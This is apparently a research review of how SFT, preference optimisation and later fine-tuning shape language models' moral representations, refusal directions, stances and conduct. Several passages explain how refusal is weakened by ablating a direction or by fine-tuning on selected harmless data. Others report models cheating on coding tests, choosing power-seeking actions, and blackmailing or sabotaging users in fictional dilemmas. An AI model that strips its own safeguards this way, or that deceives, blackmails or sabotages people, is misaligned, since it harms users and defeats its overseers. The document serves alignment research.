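Most comparisons of a model before and after alignment training treat that training as a single step. Some developers also publish intermediate versions, or *checkpoints*, and researchers who train their own models can save as many as they like. Checkpoints show when a feature appeared, and so whether alignment training added it or only kept it.

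### Moral content in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson's study of 25 versions of Olmo 3 7B provides the most detailed record from inside a model. To locate moral content, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar sentences. In a typical pair, one sentence describes a woman returning the extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and the other describes her merely counting her change before she leaves the shop. The pairs came from stories about everyday actions, fables, and the ETHICS questions. The difference of means gave one direction for each of these three collections, and together the directions span the *moral subspace*, which takes up three of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

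Reblitz-Richardson then measured how closely the moral subspace at each checkpoint matched the one in the fully pretrained base model. The table adds the angle for each cosine and two results for refusal and chance.

| What is compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace after 1,000 steps and at the end of pretraining | 0.869 | 30° |
| Moral subspace before and after SFT | 0.757 | 41° |
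| Moral subspace before SFT and after DPO | 0.757 | 41° |
| Moral subspace before SFT and after reinforcement learning | 0.757 to 0.759 | 41° |
| Base model's harmful-versus-harmless direction and the chat model's refusal direction | 0.155 | 81° |
| Two unrelated directions, by chance | 0.012 | 89° |

The subspace had practically stopped moving by the end of pretraining, and afterwards only SFT turned it.

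Reblitz-Richardson calls the change during SFT a rigid rotation that reorients the model's moral understanding without reteaching it. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements give some support for "rigid", because the three collections' directions kept almost the same arrangement among themselves as they turned. The amount of each direction that lay in the plane of the other two was 0.537, 0.664 and 0.569 in the base model, and 0.523, 0.637 and 0.555 in the chat model.

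But SFT turned the subspace by 41 degrees, more than the 30 degrees between its position after the first 1,000 steps of pretraining and its position at the end. SFT may do this to everything the model represents, since it changes how the model processes text in general. Tracking a concept unrelated to morality, such as the size of animals, through the same checkpoints would show whether the turn is specific to values.

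Other models also learn to represent moral content early. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on early checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-2 1B. All six reached 100 percent accuracy within 3,000 training steps, though each test had only 16 sentences. Accuracy can't show any improvement beyond that point, so Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to bring accuracy below 60 percent. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, moral content kept becoming more resistant to noise after the probes had stopped improving. Applying the same test before and after each stage of alignment training would be a more sensitive check on what those stages do.

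Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their chat versions. They extracted directions for five moral concerns and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labeled. Every base model distinguished every concern from a baseline of ordinary social conventions, though sometimes only slightly. In the weakest result they allow for, a moral post outscores a baseline post 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

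Alignment training then affected the models differently. Yu and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups of posts in standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap for care grew by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gaps for all five concerns shrank by between 0.09 and 0.34. They took each measurement at the layer where the base model had separated the posts best, so Qwen's gaps may have shrunk partly because moral content moved to another layer. Olmo 3's pattern of a single turn followed by no further change is therefore not a general rule about how alignment training affects moral representations.

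### What a stable representation leaves open

Reblitz-Richardson's directions separate moral text from neutral text, not right from wrong. The moral subspace could therefore stay unchanged even if alignment training reversed a model's view of a woman who returned extra change. So a subspace that survives alignment training doesn't show that the model had its values before that training.

Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether a probe's moral reading from inside Olmo 3 agreed with the verdict the model gave. They agreed 37.5 percent of the time after SFT, 47.9 percent after DPO and 50 percent in the final model. The correlation between them went from −0.19 to 0.02 and then 0.05, so even in the final model one barely predicted the other. The moral subspace did not move across these stages. The rise in agreement is small and could be chance, but the low correlation is evidence that Olmo 3's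 answers don't simply reflect what a probe can read.

Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring how much a model's answers depend on its moral representations. They added each moral direction to the activations in varying amounts and measured how far the model's answers to a morality questionnaire shifted. The shift per unit of steering rose from 0.13 in the base model to 2.62 in the chat model for Mistral 7B, and from 0.41 to 1.42 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen models, it fell to between a quarter and a half of its base-model value.

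Base models are poor at answering questionnaires, which could explain the low figures for the Mistral and Llama base models, but not why the Qwen base models responded more strongly than their chat versions. Alignment training seems to change how much moral content influences an answer, even when the base model already represented that content, and a probe would not detect that kind of change.

### Where the refusal direction comes from

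Olmo 3's refusal direction has only a weak precursor in the base model, the harmful-versus-harmless direction. The cosine between the two is 0.155, so only about 2 percent of the refusal direction's squared length (0.155² ≈ 0.024) lies along the base model's direction.

Reblitz-Richardson split the 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests into halves and computed each direction twice. The estimated reliability was 0.99, so measurement error does not explain the low figure. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that alignment training built the refusal direction mostly from scratch.

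The paper contrasts the 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999, but the 0.999 comes from comparing checkpoints within pretraining. The refusal precursor also stabilized over 13 late checkpoints, its cosine with its final form rising from 0.93 to 1. The fair comparison for the 0.155 is 0.757, the moral subspace's figure across alignment training. The difference is still large, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form.

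Some of that difference may come from where Reblitz-Richardson measured. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, while both refusal directions come from the chat template, just before the model's answer. Little in a base model's training would lead it to gather information about a request at that point. Its representation of harm might match the chat model's better at the last word of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction.

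Across the same 13 checkpoints, the precursor's cosine similarity with the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the two did not converge late in pretraining. But the checkpoints come from the third stage of base training, and Olmo 3 had already been trained on instruction data in the second, so they can't show whether that data created the faint precursor.

### A direction along which little varies

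The refusal direction also differs from its precursor in how much the activations vary along it. Reblitz-Richardson ranked this variation against that of random directions. The chat model's refusal direction was at percentile 0.0, while the precursor was at 37.4. The three axes of the moral subspace were at 59, 36 and 16. The direction for an assistant's tone of voice also had low variation, at percentile 13 in the chat model and 4.5 in the base model.

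This helps explain why deleting the refusal direction does little damage to a model's general ability. If activations hardly differ along a direction, the rest of the model can't get much information from it.

Deleting a component that varies little may still do harm, because a nearly constant component can be far from zero. Ablating it would then shift every activation by about the same amount. That could produce a general bias like the optimism of Fafuła's abliterated models, but nobody has tested this explanation.

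### Refusal before and after fine-tuning in other models

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five released versions of OLMo-2 1B on 60 harmful requests: the base model, the versions after SFT, DPO, and a round of reinforcement learning, and the final model. The base model seldom refused, and ablating its harmful-versus-harmless direction made almost no difference. All four later versions refused nearly every request. The refusal directions of the three intermediate versions were closely aligned with the final model's, so SFT had already put the direction in place.

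Ablating the refusal direction removed much less refusal from the SFT version than from the later ones. DPO and reinforcement learning seem to have left the direction unchanged while making refusal depend on it more. If so, further alignment training made refusal easier to remove from this model. Labunets warns that the stages differ in data and objective as well as in order, so the comparison can't identify what caused the change.

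Results from the two Olmo models suggest that models mostly learn to refuse after pretraining, but *Base LLMs Refuse Too* found that base models already refused about half of harmful requests. They refused only 3 percent of harmless requests, the same rate as the chat models, so they were not refusing at random. Adding a refusal direction to their activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent.

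That experiment is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. Adding a large enough multiple of a direction can push a model toward refusal even if that direction has only a small component along the one the model uses. Ablation, which removes a direction, is a stricter test. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.155 with the one the model uses leaves 98.8 percent of the latter's length, since √(1 − 0.155²) is 0.988. The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 stopped refusing after ablation, but LLaMA 1 7B did not. Vicuna, the chat model made from LLaMA 1, stopped refusing when its own direction was ablated, but not when the base model's was.

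The discussion under the post adds the case of Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public. The model refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the turns of a user and an assistant. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming it lacked the ability. One commenter pointed out that a base model only has to predict what an assistant would do, and would probably predict that a henchman would have fewer scruples. On this view, base models can refuse because they have learned how assistants behave, and alignment training makes the assistant their default character. That would explain why a model can refuse before alignment training even when the direction that later controls refusal has not yet appeared.

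### Positions on contested questions

Bhatia and colleagues measured the views expressed in models' answers, whereas the earlier measurements covered what models represent and whether they refuse. They took 550 prompts on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from an earlier dataset written by people in 75 countries, and rephrased any that were not questions. At many checkpoints during alignment training, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the authors checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

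The *drift magnitude* for a stance is the change in its average probability over a stage of training:

M = v(after) − v(before)

The *drift time* measures how early the change happened:

η = (steps until the probability comes within the margin of error of its peak or low point) / (all steps in the stage)

Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama-3-3B by SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 (the drift magnitude) and came close to its peak 9% of the way through training (a drift time of 0.09).

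Drift time probably makes the change look a little faster than it was, because each topic has only 50 questions and the margin of error is wide enough to include a probability that is still rising. Having a checkpoint only every 500 steps also makes the timing of the change less precise. Still, most of the movement clearly came early.

The result depended on the training examples. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks and answers, hardly became more neutral on immigration (0.01) but did become more supportive (0.15). Bhatia and colleagues classified 72.3 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca as supportive. The models took on the most common stance in their examples, although nobody had assembled either collection to teach a view of immigration. The Alpaca result also rules out the explanation that base models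 ramble and any training in answering questions would make them sound neutral.

Neutrality in WildChat may be a kind of refusal. Its answers come from versions of ChatGPT that tended to decline to take sides, and Joad and colleagues found that declining to speak as a person shares a core with refusing harmful requests. If the drift toward neutrality depends on the refusal direction, ablating that direction should restore the model's opinions. If the answers stayed neutral, the model would have acquired an even-handedness that doesn't depend on refusal. Bhatia and colleagues' models would suit this test well.

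### Why preference optimization changes less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on two widely used sets of preference data, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that stances changed little or not at all. Most changes were much smaller than those from SFT, but support on the climate questions rose by 0.27 with SimPO and by 0.20 with PPO.

They attribute the general stability to the data. The better and worse answers in these pairs usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style, so the training does not push the model toward a different position. This fits the adapter experiment by Ferrao and colleagues, in which training on UltraFeedback largely affected style.

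To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how support on immigration changed in Llama-3-3B with ordinary data and with contrasting data that favored supportive answers. The two columns may not have the same starting model.

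| Method | UltraFeedback | Deliberate contrast |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The contrast between answers made a very large difference to DPO but no visible difference to PPO or SimPO in these results. The similarity of answers in the data therefore helps explain why DPO usually leaves stances alone, but it does not fully explain the results for the other two methods. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and the models drifted further when Bhatia and colleagues reduced it. SimPO has no such penalty, but its training signal fades once the better answer is ahead by a set margin.

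When the data favored answers expressing opposition, DPO shifted the model toward opposition but did not make it the main stance. This follows from the DPO formula, which measures the preference for one answer over another relative to the SFT model. Suppose an SFT model supports immigration in 80 percent of its answers and opposes it in 20 percent, and that DPO triples the odds of whichever stance the data favor. If the data favor support, its odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, or 92 percent of answers. If the data favor opposition, its odds rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43 percent, so most answers still support immigration, as they did after SFT.

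### The same pattern for safety

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar division of labor in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other training.

The two versions of each model scored about the same on nearly everything the team measured. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The researchers had not expected the scores to be so similar, and they caution that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

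The experiment shows that the later stages added little to these scores, but it doesn't show that SFT produced them by itself. Google DeepMind attributes them to pretraining and SFT together. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, gives a reason not to credit the SFT examples alone. If a model learned a bad trait from examples that display it, deleting those examples should prevent the trait. The team found that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly for traits such as blackmail in a contrived test and expressions of negative emotion. The model may infer these traits from examples that don't openly display them, or it may have acquired them in pretraining.

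### What pretraining contributes to conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's conduct can come from pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the AI-related material in the training text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's material and well in the other's. These additions made up about 1 percent of the training text.

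The researchers then described situations to each base model and had it choose between two actions for an AI, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31 percent, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51 percent.

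The synthetic texts covered the same situations as these questions, so the models might only have memorized the right choices. But Tice and colleagues also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they had generated no texts. On these, the stories of good behavior still lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the stories of bad behavior made no difference.

All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The two models therefore differed in disposition, not just in knowledge, and this difference began before alignment training and persisted through it.

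Two details limit this conclusion. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. Training on examples of deception and power-seeking might have closed the gap. Also, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so alignment training does not simply preserve the inclinations a model already has.

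### Stable representations and quick changes of position

Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's expressed position can change within a tenth of an SFT run. The moral content that Reblitz-Richardson tracked was present before SFT began, and a probe could decode it perfectly throughout SFT. These findings are compatible because a model's position depends on how it weights the content it represents.

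Suppose a model represents two considerations about immigration, a possible effect on wages with a strength of 3 and refuge for people in danger with a strength of 4. Suppose its stance is a weighted sum of the two, where a positive total means support. With weights of −1 and 0.5, the total is −3 + 2 = −1, and the model opposes immigration. If training changes the weights to −0.5 and 1, the total becomes −1.5 + 4 = 2.5, and the model supports it. A probe would detect both considerations at the same strengths before and after training. In this sense, values are closer to the weights than to the considerations. Yu and colleagues' steering experiments measure how far an answer moves when a consideration grows stronger, so they are a better guide to values than a probe's accuracy.

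The contrast is easy to overstate, because Reblitz-Richardson's moral subspace also changed most during SFT, the stage that shifted the stances of Bhatia and colleagues' models and produced the refusal direction in Labunets's models. SFT may have this effect because its examples differ more from what the model would have written, or just because it comes first. Running preference optimization on a base model, using data that contrast in values, would help separate the two explanations.

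The evidence on representations and the evidence on positions also come from different models. Researchers could collect both from one model using Olmo 3's published checkpoints. They could ask each checkpoint Bhatia and colleagues' questions, measure how strongly its answers respond to its moral directions, and then repeat both steps with the refusal direction deleted. If the positions acquired during SFT remained, they would not depend on refusal, even though the model learned the two together. If the answers moved back toward the base model's, much of the apparent change in values would have been refusal.

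## What survives further training

Models are often trained further after alignment training. Companies adapt chat models to law, medicine or another language, and anyone can keep training a model whose weights are public. Ablation deletes a single direction, but further training can change every weight, so it can erode honesty or compassion along with refusal.

### The compression argument

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models have *elasticity*, a tendency to move back toward what they learned in pretraining. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives a text the probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training raises the probability of the training text, so the model can store it in fewer bits.

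A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. Ji and colleagues picture all possible answers as a tree whose branches are successive tokens, and assume that the model learns only the top levels. When datasets D₁, D₂ and so on share one tree, the probability at each branch is an average weighted by their sizes:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + …) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + …)

The code therefore suits the largest dataset best. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. According to their theorem, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further:

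|D₁| × ΔK₁ ≈ |D₂| × ΔK₂

K measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those in the dataset. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained their models on about 550 billion tokens of base data and about 4 billion tokens of SFT data, a ratio of roughly 140 to 1. By this formula, new training that moved such a model 0.001 away from its base data would move it 0.14 away from its SFT data.

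In the proof, Ji and colleagues assume that there are only two kinds of token and that larger models learn deeper trees. They also assume that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities at the ends of their trees all follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. The alignment data must be far smaller than the pretraining data and far larger than the new data. Ji and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main theoretical weakness.

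A more serious problem is that the theorem leaves out the order of training, which a theory of further training has to account for. Its formula mixes all the data together, as if the model had learned everything at once. Suppose the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, and the two contain different answers to a prompt that makes up the same share of each. The formula gives the aligned answer a probability of 1 in 1,001, but real chat models give that answer nearly every time because alignment training came last.

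The proof also has a problem with a sign. Ji and colleagues measure fit as a constant minus the code length per token, so a higher value means better compression, but they interpret a rise as a loss of fit. They prove that this value rises for both datasets when new data arrive. As written, the theorem does not establish the decline in fit that they infer from it, so the case for elasticity depends on their experiments.

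### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions, one of which was *resistance*, meaning that a model is easier to move back toward its earlier behavior than forward to new behavior. They put Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and saved three checkpoints. Then they trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward. On safe answers to risky questions, the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.2320 backward and 0.2327 forward.

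The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier checkpoints gave more uniform answers, a model could imitate those answers more easily without any tendency to revert to its earlier behavior.

*Rebound* means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it loses the effect when it is then trained toward the opposite behavior. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The same pattern appeared when the models were trained on positive film reviews and then negative ones. It also held when the order of the reviews was reversed and when DPO replaced SFT in the second stage of the review training.

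Ordinary learning explains part of this, because a model that gives the new answers a low probability receives larger gradients from them and so should change faster. That alone does not explain why it should end up lower. The best evidence that pretraining matters comes from public checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model. Checkpoints with more pretraining lost the effect of the first round faster, although their size and design were the same. Larger Qwen models also rebounded faster than smaller ones.

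But in all these experiments the second dataset directly opposed the first, so a model returning to its pretrained behavior would look much the same as one just learning the second dataset.

### Instability in both directions

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* confirms that rebound happens and proposes a different cause. Its theory covers SFT and follows a, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, where training on one answer does not spill over to others, each step changes a in proportion to

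a(1 − a) × (drive + rebound), where rebound = −aC⁺ + (1 − a)C⁻

The new data drives the change. C⁺ measures how alike the aligned answers are, as the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, and C⁻ measures the same for the other answers. SFT lowers the probability of what the model would have written unless the example contains it, and lowers it most where the model was most certain.

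Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90 percent of the time and its other answers start with one of ten equally likely words, so that C⁻ = 0.1. If every aligned answer starts with the same word, C⁺ = 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the aligned answers start with one of four equally likely words, C⁺ = 0.25 and the rebound is only −0.215. The formula does not include the pretraining data, and a badly behaved model should be as unstable as a good one.

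The experiments fit these predictions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B learned to be safe from four sets of answers, ranging from one fixed template to many different styles. After further training on harmless Alpaca examples, the models with the narrowest safety data lost safety fastest, even when they all started with equal safety scores. Models that had learned to misbehave recovered just as readily when trained on benign answers.

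The paper's results differ from those of Ji and colleagues on one point, because its models rebounded quickly no matter how long the first round of training lasted. Elasticity alone also doesn't explain why repaired models relapse faster after a longer first round of bad training. Models that had lost their safe behavior relearned it in the same way, even when researchers matched their scores before relearning began. If the models had returned to their pretrained state, nothing from the first round would have remained to speed them up. So a model that no longer behaves well in tests may still retain some of its alignment training.

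Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support for elasticity in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples from Dolly, another collection of instructions, and measured how far the outputs moved from those of the pretrained and aligned versions. Training on examples that produced large gradients left the Llama model closer to the pretrained version than training on examples with medium gradients did (a distance of 0.51 versus 0.68), and farther from the aligned version (0.14 versus 0.06). The Qwen model showed the same pattern.

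High-gradient examples therefore shifted both models toward their pretrained outputs, but Llama still ended up much closer to its aligned version. Bach and colleagues also looked for this shift in the weights by comparing the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones. They found weak agreement in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary. Answer length may explain at least part of the shift in outputs, because many of the high-gradient examples called for very short answers, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style.

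### Safety loss from harmless data

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it. He and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of the data causes most of the loss of safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on 100 selected harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers above 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random ones.

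Training on random examples does not always have such a mild effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 random harmless examples raised the rate to 83 percent in one model. When the 100 examples were chosen to conflict least with safety, the rate was still 54.2 percent. The paper concludes that conflict makes the loss worse, but that general drift is enough to cause it.

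Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, show how much the result depends on language. They had a language model generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, then trained six small chat models on each version. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests in both English and the training language. In the largest relative increase they highlight, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese as it had before.

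An English-only test would have missed this. Training in English hardly changed the same model's answers to English requests, and training in most other languages made it comply with fewer of them. The smallest models varied even more. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests in English:

| Model | Before | After English training | After Portuguese training | After Hindi training |
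|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The Qwen model probably got worse in general rather than safer, since it also complied with fewer ordinary requests. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately used strong training, but a gentler version still raised Gemma's compliance rate to between 36.8 and 44.8 percent, a smaller increase. Before this training, the models complied with fewer harmful requests in most other languages than in English, perhaps because they were less fluent in them. Some of the increase could therefore come from the models becoming more fluent in Portuguese.

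*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two common explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Alignment training may be brittle, or the original model may resist it. The multilingual results fit poorly with a simple form of the second explanation. If fine-tuning returned a model to its pretrained behavior, different harmless datasets should change that model in roughly the same way, but Gemma 3 4B became more compliant in some settings and less compliant in others.

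The size of the internal change did not predict the change in compliance either. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the direction that separates harmful from ordinary requests. English training shifted it most in five of the six models, but the English-trained versions of those models often stayed closest to the original compliance rate.

All of these figures concern refusal. A model that stops refusing may still recognize harm, as Zhao and colleagues found after training models to accept harmful instructions. There is some evidence that truthfulness declines too. Bach and colleagues trained three models on harmless examples, comparing examples that had small gradients with examples that had medium ones. In all three models, the examples that preserved refusal better also led to a higher TruthfulQA score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.2 with those examples and 42.5 with the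 others, a much larger difference than ablation usually makes.

### Compassion for animals

The clearest test of a value other than refusal concerns compassion for animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had extra training on 3,000 synthetic documents on the subject. They then trained it further on either general helpfulness or coding data, neither of which was about animals.

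To measure compassion they used ANIMA, a set of questions in which animal welfare is at stake but the user may not mention it. One comes from a farmer who wants to deal with several hundred wild horses. The model trained on helpfulness listed culling and fencing, with a price per head. The model trained on coding also recommended culling, but discussed fertility control, relocation and the ethics of each. Another language model scored the answers. These are the averages on 30 English questions:

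| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |

Earlier versions of the paper gave 18.7 and 32.0 percent for reinforcement learning, because they averaged the scores differently and over slightly different questions.

SFT on coding did not significantly change the compassion score, while SFT on helpfulness lowered it by about 40 percent. All the further training was in English, but the gap also appeared in other languages, where the coding model scored 48.6 percent and the helpfulness model 22.9 percent. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data compete with compassion for the same internal representations, but this is a guess because they did not examine the model's activations.

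Some of the loss may have causes other than a change in the model's values. SFT on helpfulness data lowered the score on the benchmark's control questions from 56 to 22 percent, which suggests that the model had become worse in general. The helpfulness data came from Dolly, which contains errors and careless answers. A model that has learned to answer briefly will also mention animal welfare less often, regardless of what it would say if asked directly.

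Reinforcement learning on coding also halved the score, so the results do not show that coding protects a value. The helpfulness and coding runs are hard to compare because they used different reward models. No run used a third subject, such as mathematics, that could show whether coding does unusually little damage or helpfulness does unusually much.

Seawell and colleagues also report that SFT on helpfulness harmed moral reasoning about people and other subjects, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about animals. On 67 English scenarios, the helpfulness model scored 46.4 percent and the coding model 71.9 percent, a gap of 25.5 points. When they tested the models again on a multilingual set that included 67 English scenarios, the gap in English was 2.8 points and not statistically significant.

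In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 10.2 percent on ANIMA without the compassion documents, and training it on 5,000 examples of general instruction data raised this to between 17.2 and 20.4 percent. If the two studies scored answers the same way, the 35.7 percent in the table means that a fair amount of the added compassion survived SFT on helpfulness. After reinforcement learning on helpfulness, little or none of it was visible.

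The comparison also suggests that each model was moving toward the attitude typical of its new examples, rather than simply returning to its pretrained state. General instruction data raised a low score in one study and lowered a high one in the other. Bhatia and colleagues saw the same pattern with opinions on immigration.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Seawell and colleagues trained a model on data unrelated to the value they were measuring. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI instead rewarded good conduct directly. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, and generated conversations that test these traits in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own scoring criteria. In one, a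 user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier exists, and the model should withdraw the claim.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. The model trained with the conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built for other purposes. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

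The effect carried over to other subjects. When the added 5 percent was only about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A version trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health questions.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. This matches the animal study in one respect, since training for helpfulness did not strengthen other values in either study.

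Refusal accounts for some of the gain, since refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent of responses on the alignment evaluations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. So reinforcement learning can improve a model's conduct in ways other than making it refuse more. It would be worth testing whether those improvements survive ablation, but nobody has yet ablated refusal in such a model.

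### After training on bad medical advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the model on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, which in other models has caused emergent misalignment. They did the same to a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better on every evaluation, and the table shows how far each score fell:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
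|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the bad behavior spread to other subjects in the model trained on beneficial traits. Training on beneficial traits therefore protected mainly against a general change of character, and much less against learning the bad advice itself.

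The comparison can't show that the beneficial traits provided this protection. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might make good behavior harder to remove. The obvious control is the model trained on standard data alone, which they used in their other experiments.

They did use that control in a test with prompts. An instruction to behave like a careless medical adviser lowered the control's average score on five health evaluations by 0.251, but lowered the score of the model trained on beneficial traits by only 0.119. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. Training on beneficial traits therefore made the model harder to mislead by prompting than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Whether it also made the model harder to retrain is unknown. Resistance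 to prompts does not guarantee resistance to retraining, since Chua and colleagues' method made models resist jailbreaks without making them much harder to retrain.

### Breadth, reasons and timing

Varied training seems to help values last. In *Alignment Dynamics*, safety declined more slowly when models had learned it from varied answers, and OpenAI's beneficial conversations covered many traits and fields. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because training on conversations about health alone also improved behavior in other areas.

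Anthropic's experience suggests that the content of the training examples matters as much as their range. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging their work in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of bad actions only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked at least as well.

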